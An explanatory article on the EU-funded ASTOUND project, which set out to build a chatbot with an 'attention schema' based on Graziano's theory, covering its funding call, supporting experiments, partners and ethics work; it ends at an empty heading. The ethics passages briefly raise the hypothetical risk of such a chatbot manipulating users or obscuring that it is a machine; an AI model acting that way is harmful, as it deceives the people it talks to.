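# The ASTOUND project: how a European plan for a chatbot with artificial consciousness was founded, funded and carried out

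## What is ASTOUND, and which European funding call did it come from?

ASTOUND is a European research project that set out to make chatbots better at conversation by giving them a form of artificial consciousness. Its full title, which begins *Improving social competences of virtual agents through artificial consciousness*, also names the theory behind the work, the *Attention Schema Theory*. This theory, from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, holds that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and that this model is why people say they are aware. The researchers wanted to build such a model, an "attention schema", into a chatbot and find out whether the chatbot then understood language better. The European Innovation Council (EIC), the European Union's funder of high-risk technology, paid for the project under grant 101071191. The Universidad Politécnica de Madrid (UPM),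 which the website DeepSync lists as coordinator, managed the grant for all the partners.

ASTOUND uses "consciousness" in a narrower sense than the title may suggest, since a chatbot could meet either of the project's two descriptions of it without feeling anything. On the project's website, the ASTOUND team equates artificial consciousness with having an attention schema. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by the eight projects funded under the same call, describes ASTOUND's version as a conversational system's ability to keep a discussion coherent and in context, regulate itself, and sustain both short and long interactions with people.

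### How the European Union funds such research

ASTOUND's money came from Horizon Europe, the EU's research and innovation programme for 2021 to 2027. The European Innovation Council (EIC) is the part of that programme meant to turn research into products. It began in full in March 2021, after a pilot under the previous programme, with a budget of over €10 billion, as Research Professional News reported in an article where one of the EIC's programme managers gives applicants advice on its themed calls.

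The European Commission's *EIC Work Programme 2021* (2021), the legal document for that year's spending, sets out the EIC's three main schemes. Pathfinder pays for early research into the scientific basis of a new technology. Transition helps a team turn the results into something with a plausible use and a business plan, and the Accelerator backs individual companies bringing a product to market. A Pathfinder project may therefore get more money later if its results look useful, and ASTOUND's partners eventually took that route.

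Researchers can propose an idea on any subject through Pathfinder's open call, but in a Pathfinder Challenge the EIC sets the theme in advance and picks several projects that approach it from different or even competing directions. A programme manager, who is a temporary member of staff at the Commission or one of its agencies, manages the projects as a portfolio, steers them towards common goals and oversees reviews of their progress against agreed milestones. After a review, the Commission can ask for changes, and it can suspend or end a project that has missed its milestones or lost its relevance.

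Selection takes two steps. Expert evaluators first score each proposal out of five on three criteria, and the Commission combines their average marks in a weighted sum:

overall score = 0.6 × excellence + 0.2 × impact + 0.2 × implementation

"Excellence" covers the proposal's relevance to the challenge, its novelty and the plausibility of its method. "Impact" covers economic and social benefits and the plans for exploiting the results, and "implementation" covers the team, the work plan and the use of resources. A proposal needs at least 4 for excellence, 3.5 for impact and 3 for implementation, so one that only just met all three minimums would score 3.7 overall.

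A committee of evaluators and programme managers then considers all the remaining proposals together. It sorts them into categories, such as technical area or level of risk, and chooses from the best in each to form a coherent set of projects. A proposal can therefore lose to a lower-scoring one that fills a gap in the portfolio. An outsider can infer from funding under a challenge that experts found the plan strong and that it suited the mix, but not that they thought the underlying theory was true.

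The Commission keeps a public database of funded projects called CORDIS. Each record includes a short description of the project, its objective, the call and funding scheme, and the EU contribution to each participant. The ASTOUND record, *A new way to bring consciousness to AI*, lists the call as HORIZON-EIC-2021-PATHFINDERCHALLENGES-01. The objective describes work the partners had yet to do, so it is good evidence of what they promised but not of what they achieved.

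### The call for "Awareness Inside"

That identifier covers five challenges, which the EIC opened together on 15 June 2021. One was "Awareness Inside", which has its own topic number ending in 01-01. The other four covered tools to measure and stimulate brain tissue, cell and gene therapy, green hydrogen, and engineered living materials, rather than AI or consciousness as such. EISMEA, the agency that carries out the EIC's programmes, promised in its announcement, *The Pathfinder Challenge calls worth €132 million are open* (2021), to concentrate on the research with the highest risk and the highest potential gain.

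The European Innovation Council gave its reasons for the topic in *EIC Pathfinder challenge*, the page that announced it. AI researchers had pursued awareness for decades but made slow progress because they could not agree on what it means to be aware. Most accounts started from a single human subject, which made awareness hard to study in other species or measure in a machine. Trust was also a practical concern, since some had argued that people will never accept robots, chatbots or decision-support systems as partners unless they can credit these systems with some awareness and real understanding.

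The EIC also made a much bolder claim of its own, that a system must have awareness before it can truly understand a situation in context and adapt to it. It offered no evidence for this on the page, and many AI researchers would dispute it. But the whole challenge depends on the claim, because a technology funder would have little reason to pay for awareness if it did nothing for a machine's performance. ASTOUND in effect tests the claim in one field, through its central hypothesis that a chatbot with an attention schema will understand language better.

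Every proposal had to address three expected outcomes, and ASTOUND's plan follows them closely. First, the EIC wanted new concepts of awareness that apply to systems other than humans, with some way to recognise or measure it. ASTOUND offered the attention schema, and Della Santina and colleagues report that the team also aimed at new measures of consciousness in people and machines. Second, the EIC wanted a proof of principle, or a prototype validated in the laboratory, in which awareness made a real difference to performance, reliability or the user's experience. Its examples included safer self-driving cars, support for surgeons and chatbot conversation. Third, it wanted "an integrative approach for awareness engineering", including its tools, limits, and ethical and regulatory requirements.

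The objective that CORDIS records for ASTOUND repeats that last phrase almost word for word: "an Integrative Approach For Awareness Engineering to establish consciousness in machines". It was reasonable for the applicants to use the funder's vocabulary, as applicants generally do, because relevance to the challenge counted towards the criterion with the heaviest weight. Still, this is a reason to read the grander sentences of the objective partly as responses to the call. But the applicants themselves added the promise to establish *consciousness*, which went a step further than the awareness engineering the EIC had asked for.

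ASTOUND was an odd fit for the call in one respect, because the EIC had complained that concepts of consciousness were too centred on the individual human, and the proposal was built on a theory of the human brain. The applicants answered that the theory describes a kind of information processing that a machine could also carry out. The EIC had also raised the issue of trust, worrying about whether people can ascribe awareness to machines. The ASTOUND team reversed this. They wanted a machine that ascribes consciousness to itself and to the people it talks to, and uses that to predict what they will do.

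The European Commission set aside €132 million for the five challenges, to be split about equally at some €26 million each. It considered grants of up to €4 million appropriate, though applicants could ask for more if they justified it, and it would cover 100% of eligible costs. Awareness Inside was open only to groups of at least three partners, and proposals had to comply with the EU's principles for trustworthy AI. Applicants had to submit their proposals, of no more than 25 pages, by 17:00 Brussels time on 27 October 2021.

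### The eight winners

The Commission received 403 eligible proposals across the five challenges and selected 39, just under one in ten. It promised them up to €145 million, an average of about €3.7 million each, according to the announcement published by Engineers Ireland as *NUI Galway green hydrogen project to receive European Innovation Council funding*. These figures cover the whole call, so the success rate for Awareness Inside alone may have been different.

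Eight of the 39 were awareness projects. The table gives each project's coordinator and planned length, taken from the European Innovation Council's list of selected projects, *EIC Pathfinder Challenges*. It also gives a summary of each project's idea from the joint paper by Della Santina and colleagues.

| Project | Coordinator at selection | Months | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTOUND | Indeep AI, Spain | 36 | A chatbot with a model of its own attention and that of others |
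| CAVAA | Radboud University, Netherlands | 48 | Awareness as a way of coping with what an agent cannot perceive directly, such as the future or other minds |
| EMERGE | University of Pisa, Italy | 48 | Shared awareness that emerges in groups of very simple agents, such as robot swarms |
| METATOOL | UPM, Spain | 48 | Robots that monitor their own uncertainty and invent tools |
| SUSTAIN | Aalto University, Finland | 42 | Buildings whose networked sensors monitor themselves and the mood of the occupants |
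| SymAware | Newcastle University, United Kingdom | 36 | Drones and self-driving vehicles that track risks and the intentions of others |
| SYMBIOTIK | University of Luxembourg | 48 | Data displays that adapt to the user's state and emotions during critical decisions |
| VALAWAI | Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) | 48 | AI that represents human values and norms and can justify its decisions by them |

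"Awareness" means very different things for the projects in these rows. For SymAware, it is close to what a pilot means by situational awareness. For VALAWAI, it means having explicit representations of values and reasoning with them. Della Santina and colleagues acknowledge that the projects' views of awareness range from direct opposition to consciousness, in EMERGE, to "almost a synonym of hard consciousness", in ASTOUND.

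That description of ASTOUND seems to conflict with the project's own section of the same paper. "Hard" alludes to the philosopher David Chalmers's hard problem, the question of why there is any subjective experience at all, but the ASTOUND team defines consciousness by what a system can do in conversation. The more natural reading is that ASTOUND used the word more freely than the other projects did, but meant something engineers could build and test.

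Other projects also borrowed from the science of the mind. CAVAA rests on a theory of mind and brain called Distributed Adaptive Control, and METATOOL uses active inference, a model from neuroscience. ASTOUND stood out because it took a theory meant to explain why humans believe they have subjective experience and applied it to dialogue. Five of the eight projects planned experiments with robots or autonomous vehicles, while ASTOUND would be tested in conversation. A machine can easily sound aware in conversation, whatever is going on inside it, so the choice of measurements was unusually important.

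The European Innovation Council (EIC) has since changed how it describes the purpose of all eight projects. On its portfolio page, *Awareness inside*, it now says the mission is to strengthen Europe's position in the race for future generative AI by exploring whether such systems could gain some or all of the functions associated with consciousness. The 2021 call did not mention generative AI. The call was a one-off, though Pathfinder Challenges continue with other themes.

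### From selection to grant

According to ASTOUND's website, the award came in the first quarter of 2022, which most likely refers to the news that the proposal had won. Under the official timetable, applicants would hear the result about five months after the deadline, around the end of March. The Commission then had to prepare and sign a grant agreement with each selected group, which it expected to do within eight months of the deadline, by late June. It announced that the projects would start in July 2022, but the portfolio as a whole began in October and ASTOUND in December, as the European Innovation Council records in *Project name*.

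The European Innovation Council's list of selected projects gives ASTOUND's coordinator as Indeep AI SL, a Spanish company, with a recommended contribution of €3,330,898. UPM, which later took over the role, was listed as the coordinator only of METATOOL. Under the call's rules, the coordinator submits the proposal on behalf of the group, so Indeep AI was probably the formal applicant. Neither the list nor the project's website explains the change.

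Who first had the idea is less clear. Graziano conceived the theory, and the ASTOUND team counts him as a member, but the plan to put it into a chatbot was not necessarily his. Another candidate is Guido Manzi, who co-wrote the joint paper and whom ASTOUND's *Partners* page lists under the firm Alien Technology Transfer with expertise in artificial intelligence. Neither page credits anyone with conceiving the proposal. The evaluators' comments went to the applicants, and the EIC's list of winners has no scores or ranks, so it doesn't show how ASTOUND compared with the seven other selected projects.

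## What did the project promise to build, and on what theory?

ASTOUND's plan is based on *The Attention Schema Theory* (2017), a paper that Graziano, of Princeton University, wrote for engineers. Graziano hoped to offer insights into consciousness "concrete enough, and mechanistic enough, that engineers can build upon it". The project's objective on CORDIS describes the promised insights in the same words. The partners set out to build on the theory, as Graziano had invited engineers to do, but they made firmer promises than Graziano had.

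### How the theory works

Graziano set out to explain why people claim to have subjective experience and why they are so sure of it, which is a narrower goal than explaining consciousness as most people understand it. The argument starts from the idea that every claim a person makes depends on information in the brain. Someone holding an apple can say so because the visual system has built a model of the apple and the brain also keeps a model of the body, called the body schema. Speech draws on these models and has no direct access to the apple or the arm, so if a model is wrong, the person's report will be wrong too.

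*The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) describes attention as a contest in which signals compete for the brain's limited computing resources. A sudden movement or a decision to concentrate can help a signal win. The brain processes the winning signal in more depth and spreads it more widely, so it has more influence on decisions and memory. Memories and thoughts compete in the same way as sights and sounds, so attention in this sense covers much more than where someone is looking.

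The brain has to control this contest, and a basic principle of control engineering is that a good controller contains a model of the thing it controls. For movement, that model is the body schema, which tracks the limbs and predicts where they will be next. Graziano proposes that the brain has an equivalent for attention, the attention schema, which describes what attention does, tracks its current state and predicts its effects.

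Both models leave out a great deal. People cannot sense the individual fibres in their muscles, because the brain can move an arm without that information. Similarly, the attention schema leaves out physical details such as neurons and competing signals, and represents attention as a kind of mental grip on things.

This gap produces the claim to be aware. Graziano imagines asking a robot holding an apple about its mental relationship to the apple. If it had only models of the apple and its own body, it would lack the information to answer. With an attention schema, it could report a mental grasp of the apple. If someone then asked about the physical properties of that grasp, the robot would have none to report and would describe something non-physical inside itself. Graziano thinks people are in the same position, and that what they call awareness is the brain's rough model of its own attention.

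A machine's claim to be aware has to come from a detailed model beneath the level of language, which allows flexible and consistent answers to further questions. A phone playing a recording of "I am aware of the apple" has no such model, so it would not count. The condition matters for chatbots because they learn from human writing and can talk fluently about awareness without such a model.

People also apply the schema to each other. Predicting whether Frank will eat a sandwich requires knowing whether he is aware of it, and in Graziano's account, attributing awareness to Frank means building a simplified model of his attention. Some evidence for this comes from the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back and side of the brain. It is active when people judge what others are aware of, and damage there can leave a patient unaware of everything on one side of space. Graziano cautions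 that scientists still understand the region poorly.

Some behavioural evidence also supports the theory. A stimulus that people are unaware of can still attract their attention, but they control that attention badly. They cannot hold it on the stimulus, or suppress it when the stimulus is a distraction. One would expect this if awareness reflects a working model of attention, though Graziano wanted more experiments.

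Graziano gave two practical reasons for building such a model into a machine. The first was better control of the machine's limited resources, though he admitted he did not know whether the brain's method would be of any use to a computer. The second, which he found more compelling, was that a machine cannot be socially competent unless it can attribute consciousness to people. He also conceded that the theory was not yet specific enough to serve as an engineer's blueprint, so ASTOUND had to supply one.

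### The planned chatbot

The objective on CORDIS describes an architecture with three parts. The first is the attention that modern language models already have. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, each word or fragment of a word has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. The network compares each query with every key to get a set of scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The output for each word is a weighted mix of the values, so "it" can draw mainly on the noun it refers to. A large model does this many times in parallel in every layer, so there is no single spotlight.

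The second part is a long-term memory module, which would let stored information interact with what the user was saying. The third is the attention schema, which was to "determine empathic and trustworthy decision-making". Della Santina and colleagues add that it would predict where the chatbot's own attention and the user's would go next. The user's attention would give a clue to their goals, and the chatbot could also describe what it was attending to. But neither text explains how a prediction about attention would lead to an empathic decision, even though most of the promise depends on that step.

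The partners stated their hypothesis about language understanding more strongly in their first-year report than in the objective. In the report, which CORDIS publishes as *Improving social competences of virtual agents through artificial consciousness*, they wrote that the improvement would be "unambiguous", whereas Graziano doubted whether the trick would help computers at all.

According to the same report, the "social competences" in the project's title meant that the chatbot should choose a register (a level of formality and vocabulary) that suits the occasion, adapt to the person it is talking to, and stay coherent over a long conversation. A model of the listener's attention could plausibly help with register and adaptation. Coherence probably depends at least as much on memory, which the plan also included, so a fair test of the attention schema would compare two chatbots that were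 identical except for that schema. The team at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf (UKE) did intend to compare how chatting with a "conscious" chatbot and with one "without consciousness" affected people.

UKE was also preparing the "Turing-Graziano test", a new way to evaluate consciousness in both people and chatbots. In the first year the team tested large language models and many people on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. The team planned to develop the new test from that work, but the partners did not give a procedure or pass mark for it in their report.

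The name recalls Alan Turing's test, in which a judge talks to an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The paper *Probing for consciousness in machines* points out that Turing meant this as a test of intelligence, and that some language models since GPT-4 have arguably passed it. A test based on Graziano's theory would have to go beyond conversation and show that the answers came from an internal model of attention. Researchers can look for such a model inside an artificial network but have no equally direct way to find one in a person, so it is hard to design a single test for both.

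### Evidence from artificial agents

When the partners applied for the grant in October 2021, they could point to a recent experiment from Graziano's laboratory. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a small neural network to play catch. The agent moves a paddle to catch a ball that falls through a grid of 10 by 10 pixels in ten steps. Random noise fills the grid except inside a "spotlight" of 3 by 3 pixels, which the agent must steer to keep the ball in view. A second grid, the attention schema, shows where the spotlight is. The agent earns 5 points for perfect tracking and 2 for a catch, and loses points for mistakes.

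After 150,000 training games, the agent scored about 3.5 for tracking and 0.8 for catching. Its scores dropped sharply when the researchers blanked out the schema. An agent trained without a schema from the start reached only about 0.4 for tracking. That agent could in principle have located the spotlight from the main grid, where the spotlight shows up as a clear patch, so the schema mainly put existing information into a more usable form. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or one with more training, might have managed without a schema.

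They had also given the agent a finished schema, which leaves open whether a machine would develop one by itself. In a 2024 study from Osnabrück University, *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues gave a similar agent a spare square that it could move freely, with no built-in link to the spotlight. This agent scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking. The score fell to 0.93 when the researchers randomised the square's movements, and an agent trained without the square scored −0.39. The agent had learned to use the square as a rough pointer to the spotlight. A separate network could locate the spotlight 60% of the time from the noisy grid alone, and 81% of the time when it also had the square. An exact, hard-wired copy of the spotlight worked no better than this learned pointer.

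The square helped most when noise filled about half the pixels. It helped less with little noise, and also with total noise, when the spotlight stands out clearly. An attention schema therefore seems useful when an agent cannot easily tell where its attention is. The game of catch does not show whether a language model has this difficulty.

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, moved closer to ASTOUND's plan by using transformer-style attention. Their teams of agents had to cooperate to avoid ghosts in one game and clean a maze in another. The researchers compared five ways of connecting attention to a second network that might control it. In the version closest to Graziano's theory, the second network learns to predict the result of attention and can switch off individual attention scores. This version did best, but the researchers described its lead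 in their preliminary results as "marginal advantages", and they did not test language.

CORDIS lists this paper among ASTOUND's publications, but it is poor evidence of what the European grant paid for, because the Montreal researchers credited Canadian funders and thanked the ASTOUND team only for "stimulating discussions".

Graziano's laboratory then adapted the same design to test whether a schema helps agents understand each other, the part of the theory ASTOUND most needed. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Farrell, Ziman and Graziano recorded the attention patterns of "sender" networks as they classified pictures. "Receiver" networks had to tell the real patterns from scrambled ones, a task where guessing would score 50%.

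| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| Sender without schema | 54.58% | 52.78% |

Giving the sender a schema raised accuracy by about 22 points on average, while giving the receiver one raised it by only about 6. So the schema mostly made a network easier to read, and helped it less in reading others. This is a problem for ASTOUND, because its chatbot had to read its users. A schema also gave the receiver almost no advantage when the sender lacked one. If Graziano is right, people do have a schema, but the experiment doesn't show that a machine's schema would match theirs well enough to help.

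The large effect may also have a simpler explanation. The schema switched off some of the sender's attention scores, and the ordinary networks had no such mechanism. That alone could have made real patterns easier to tell from scrambled ones, even if predicting its own attention did not help the network. Farrell and colleagues did check whether a schema improves networks in general, and found no significant gain in classifying pictures.

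They also had pairs of networks colour in a picture together, with a shared reward for covering new pixels and a penalty for choosing the same ones. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs with no schema 1.76. The gain is modest but in the direction the theory predicts. The American company AE Studios and the US National Institute of Mental Health supported this work.

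The closest approach to a language model came from Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*. Guido Manzi of ASTOUND is one of the authors, as is Dianbo Liu, who led the 2023 study. They inserted a small extra network into a transformer at the point where it computes its attention scores. This network matches each pattern of scores to the nearest entries in a limited "codebook", rebuilds the pattern from them and adds the result to the original scores. The training minimises

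total loss = task loss + λ × (reconstruction loss + codebook loss)

so the model learns its task and, at the same time, a compressed description of its own attention. The number λ sets how much the description counts.

The results were best on pictures. When one model handled two tasks about triangles, accuracy rose from 78.66% to 96.71%. Most other gains in multitask tests were much smaller, and the best version gained only 0.02 points on photographs of eye disease. The module also made the model more vulnerable to one type of deliberately misleading image on one dataset, though it helped against another type.

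For language, the researchers added the module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, and tested it on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. On RTE, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.4%. On film reviews it rose from 89.9% to 90.5%, and on judging how similar two sentences are, the difference was well within what chance could produce. Some of the gains may come from the setup, because by the researchers' description, the ordinary model had to relearn its last layer from random values, while the model with the module kept its trained weights there.

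GLUE tests natural language understanding, so these results bear most directly on ASTOUND's hypothesis, and they are far from a clear improvement. They also provide little evidence about social competence, because the tasks involve single sentences or pairs of sentences and no conversation. Saxena and colleagues left large language models to future work.

### What "consciousness" could mean here

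Della Santina and colleagues report that ASTOUND uses awareness and artificial consciousness "mostly as interchangeable terms". But it defines them in two ways, as a quality of conversation and as having an attention schema, and a system can meet one definition without meeting the other. A chatbot might converse coherently without modelling its attention. The agent that plays catch models its attention but cannot speak, so it fails the conversational definition. Wilterson and Graziano ask whether that agent is conscious and answer "yes and no", because it has a simple version of the information that leads people to think they are conscious.

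Many people would say that what matters is whether the machine feels anything, which neither definition addresses. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Seth calls this position biological naturalism, a term that also appears in the title of a longer article, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Part of the argument, which the Berggruen Institute singled out when it gave the 2026 essay a prize, is that simulating something is different from producing it. A computer model of digestion doesn't digest anything, and a model of a conscious brain might likewise feel nothing. If so, a chatbot could have a perfect attention schema and still not experience anything.

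Graziano's *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024) offers an answer to this, though not as a reply to Seth. Even if living tissue does produce a feeling, the feeling must also change the activity of people's neurons, or they could not know about it or report it. Most theories, Graziano argues, try to explain how the brain produces the feeling but not how the feeling gets back into the brain as information. Being in the brain is not enough to make something known to a person, since nobody can sense the pattern of blood flowing through their own brain. But once the brain has a model that contains the information, that model explains why the person claims to be conscious, and a machine with the same kind of model would make the claim for the same reason.

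I think this is a real difficulty for anyone who treats feeling as something separate from the brain's physical workings.

Seth could reply that the processes of life are physical and affect neurons all the time, so their influence on the brain is no mystery. He could also say that Graziano has explained why people claim to have experience but not the experience itself. Graziano accepts that description. He wrote in 2017 that the theory "emphatically does not explain how we have a subjective experience". They disagree about whether anything is left to explain after the claim has been explained.

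The chatbot's performance could not settle this. If its dialogue improved, Graziano could point to the benefits of an attention schema, but Seth could accept those benefits and still deny that the machine felt anything. The improvement might also have come from the memory module or a stronger language model. A failure would be just as inconclusive, because Graziano had allowed from the start that computers might not need the brain's solution, and a theory about people could still be correct even if the chatbot was disappointing.

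Seth's other objection, which applies whichever of them is right, is that machines that merely seem conscious can exploit people's psychological vulnerabilities and distort their moral priorities. ASTOUND's stated final goal was to promote machines from tools to "(empathic) partners", and progress toward that goal would make its chatbot seem more conscious.

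## Who took part, what was Michael Graziano's role, and how was the money divided?

Four organisations met in Madrid on 19 December 2022 to start ASTOUND. They were the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid (UPM), the company Indeep AI, the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf (UKE) and the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris. Luis Fernando D'Haro (2022), in *ASTOUND Kick-off meeting*, names sixteen people in the group photograph, eleven from UPM, three from Indeep AI and one each from UKE and ENS. Graziano does not appear in the photograph.

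EU projects usually divide their work into numbered work packages, each with a lead partner and promised outputs called deliverables. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the partners' public account of the first year, describes the work by institution instead, without package numbers or leads. The division is fairly clear. UPM built the dialogue system, Indeep AI worked on the attention schema, UKE tested people and machines, and ENS looked at bias in language.

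### Madrid: the chatbot and its marks

UPM also managed the grant. At the partners' second meeting, on 18 January 2023, Giorgos Kontaxakis of UPM handled the administrative business, according to the ASTOUND team (2023). Fernando Fernández led the discussion of what the chatbot should talk about and which data it should learn from. The partners identified up to four existing collections of dialogues as highly relevant, but UPM later created a new one, about works of art, to help train the chatbot. The UPM researchers generated these dialogues with ChatGPT, according to the title of their 2024 paper on CORDIS.

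D'Haro, who belongs to UPM's Speech Technology and Machine Learning Group, specialises in dialogue systems and in programs that grade them. These programs are useful because human judges are slow and expensive, and a team that changes its chatbot every week cannot keep recruiting new ones. *Automatic Detection of Inconsistencies and Hierarchical Topic Classification for Open-Domain Chatbots* (D'Haro, 2023) describes a method directly relevant to the coherence ASTOUND had promised. The chatbot is asked the same question in several different wordings, and an algorithm groups similar replies to estimate how many different answers it has given, which should be only one if the chatbot is consistent.

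The researchers tried this on four leading chatbots with 15 questions, each asked in its original wording and in seven paraphrases. The mean squared error of the estimates was 3.2, so the algorithm was typically off by about 1.8 answers. That is a sizeable error with only eight replies to sort, although D'Haro calls the method precise. The experiment did show that even large language models contradicted themselves when someone reworded a question.

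UPM's other grading program, Panel of Experts, scores a single reply in a conversation. It has one shared language network and several small add-on modules, each trained on a different kind of dialogue. The final score is either the average of the modules' scores or the score from the module whose training data most resembles the conversation. On 16 collections of dialogues, the program's rankings correlated with those of human judges at about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. D'Haro credits ASTOUND with supporting this work, which UPM carried out with the National University of Singapore. But a journal had already accepted the paper by the meeting of 18 January, seven weeks after the project began, so the researchers must have done most of the work before the grant started.

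It is generally hard to tell from publications who did what in a project. CORDIS lists fifty for ASTOUND, and most have authors from the UPM team. Many concern dialogue, speech or museum guides, but three are about detecting Parkinson's disease from motion sensors and two are about matching pictures with smells. The partners had said in their first-year report that they would use sensors to study how people interact with the chatbot, so the motion work had some connection to the plan. But researchers often credit several grants in one paper, so the list is a better guide to what UPM's groups were working on than to what the EU's money paid for.

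Only one of the fifty titles, that of the Montreal paper by Liu and colleagues, contains the words "attention schema". Canadian funders paid for that paper. The list does not include the 2025 attention-schema paper by Saxena and colleagues, which Manzi co-authored.

### Indeep AI and Alien Technology Transfer

Indeep AI worked on the attention schema, the feature that set ASTOUND apart from other chatbot projects. During the first year, according to CORDIS, the company worked out with Graziano how to add the schema to a transformer and ran several experiments. The partners called the results promising, but said the mechanism needed more work before anyone could apply it to harder problems or to conversation. So after a year, different partners were still developing the attention schema and the chatbot separately, though they had planned how to join the two. In February 2023 D'Haro presented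 a design for the chatbot's modules that started from Indeep AI's proposal.

Guido Manzi led the work on the attention schema, but the project's own accounts differ on which company he worked for. At the kick-off, D'Haro identified him as being with Indeep AI. The report of the January meeting lists him under Alien Technology Transfer, presenting the architecture that "his team" had proposed, while the report of the February meeting credits the same presentation to Manzi of Indeep AI. ASTOUND's Partners page lists Alien Technology Transfer as a member of the consortium and does not mention Indeep AI.

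Indeep AI and Alien Technology Transfer appear to be two companies with one team. Indeep AI is a Spanish limited company, while Alien Technology Transfer has given addresses in Rome and London, so one is not simply a new name for the other. The joint paper by Della Santina and colleagues lists Manzi's affiliation as "Alien Venture Studio, Alien Technology Transfer, Rome". A venture studio sets up start-ups and often lends them its own staff. If it set up Indeep AI, that would explain the shared team, but this is an inference, and nobody on the project has publicly described the ownership.

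Indeep AI was most likely the formal partner. The European Innovation Council named it as coordinator when selecting the proposal, and it is the company that appears in the first-year report. Alien Technology Transfer probably supplied people and commercial experience, since the ASTOUND team cites that company's "extended experience" when promising a fast route from research to market.

### Hamburg: testing people and machines

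Cristina Becchio, a professor of neuroscience in UKE's neurology department, led the psychological work. ASTOUND needed psychologists because the engineers' scoring programs rate the quality of a chatbot's replies but cannot measure whether it understands what someone else believes. By February 2023, Becchio was already presenting initial experiments on the limits of existing chatbots.

These grew into a much larger study of theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave language models and people the same five written tests, on false beliefs, irony, hints, social blunders and stories in which characters say things that are not literally true. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, so that one chat could not affect another, and about 50 people took each test. Four of the five tests were publicly available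 and might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also wrote new questions with the same logic. Five people marked the answers and checked one another's marking on a fifth of the sessions.

The authors' affiliations extend beyond the four partners to the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa and the universities of Trento and Turin. Manzi and Alessandro Rufo, two of the three people from Indeep AI at the kick-off, are co-authors. Their part in the testing did little harm here, since OpenAI and Meta had made the models. It would be more of a concern in a test of ASTOUND's own chatbot, because they would be helping to judge their own work.

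### Paris and the ethics work

One of ENS's two strands of work was to detect biases that a chatbot picks up from its training text and find ways to evaluate and remove the resulting behaviour. Thierry Poibeau worked on this subject. CORDIS lists a 2023 paper in French that he wrote with P. Gallienne on what "bias" means in language models, and a 2024 paper on bias, subjectivity and norms.

Aïda Elamrani, a philosopher of science at the Institut Jean Nicod, part of ENS, took on the other strand, which covered ethics and the idea of machine consciousness. Her view was more cautious than the grant's objective. In a conference talk in Taormina in May 2023, she pointed out that experts disagree about whether a mechanism can be conscious. She suggested that one possible compromise is to see consciousness as a kind of virtual reality that computation produces, but whether a machine could then have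 it would depend on what one means by "information".

Elamrani also reported to the partners on setting up an outside ethics board. The partners had chosen its members by September 2023, when a post on the project's blog listed the ethical risks they had found so far. The chatbot might discriminate against some groups, manipulate people into a particular position, use their data without their knowledge or fail to make clear at all times that it is a machine. The team was also concerned about whether anyone could explain and audit its answers, how to rein it in if its performance got worse, who would be legally and morally responsible for errors or dangerous suggestions, and what long-term effects the technology would have.

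Most of these risks apply to any chatbot, but manipulation is especially relevant to ASTOUND. Predicting a user's attention could help the chatbot explain something more clearly, or equally to persuade the user without their noticing. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine is also somewhat at odds with building a machine that attributes consciousness to itself. The published list does not mention possible harm to the chatbot. This fits the project's narrow definition of artificial consciousness, which does not require the chatbot to feel anything.

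Nine months into the project, the team still described choosing which risks to avoid as its most pressing issue. It was using the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, a checklist for finding and rating risks, and the Commission's guidance on building ethics into a system's design. But such checklists have no legal force. Celia Fernández Aller and Jesús Salgado Criado, who presented the project's ethics work at a congress in Valencia in May 2023, wanted to add an approach based on human rights law. Hundreds of ethical codes exist with no consensus among them, whereas human rights offer a common set of principles. The EU's AI Act would also let regulators take action against irresponsible developers. The team accepted that it would have to study what the Act meant for "future conscious chatbots".

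The partners justified this effort partly by self-interest, because they assumed that ethics would bring trust and so reduce the risk of the project failing. That is a sensible way to get engineers to take part, but it is less useful for deciding what to do when an ethical precaution would make the product worse, for instance if users found a chatbot less engaging because it kept reminding them that it was a machine.

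### Graziano's part

Graziano supplied the theory and advised the people who were trying to apply it. ASTOUND's home page describes him as part of the team, responsible for bringing out what attention schema theory implies for how people produce and understand language. The project badly needed this work, because Graziano's laboratory had shown that a schema helped a small network steer a visual spotlight, which is far from holding a conversation. The team described the link between language and consciousness as "more subtle, but maybe even deeper" than the link with visual attention.

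Graziano made three documented contributions to the project. At the January 2023 meeting, he commented on how well the architecture presented by Manzi's team connected with the theory. He then worked with Indeep AI on the implementation during the first year. He also co-authored the theory-of-mind study, both the 2023 preprint and the published version. The team has not said what his January comments were or how they changed the design, so it is hard to tell how much he shaped it.

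UPM ran ASTOUND, Manzi led the session on the architecture, and Becchio's group in Hamburg led the study of theory of mind. There is no sign that Graziano directed any part of the project, so describing it as his chatbot would overstate his responsibility for it.

Princeton's position is less certain. The ASTOUND team lists Graziano under the Princeton Neuroscience Institute on its Partners page, beside Manzi and Elamrani, but does not name Princeton among the consortium's members in the page's introduction. D'Haro did not count Princeton among the organisations at the kick-off either. American universities can join Horizon Europe projects, but they normally have to fund their own participation. Graziano therefore probably took part either as an outside expert or through a Princeton partnership without EU funding. None of the project's accounts mentions a payment to him or the university,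 and American funders paid for his laboratory's own 2024 experiments with attention schemas.

### The grant

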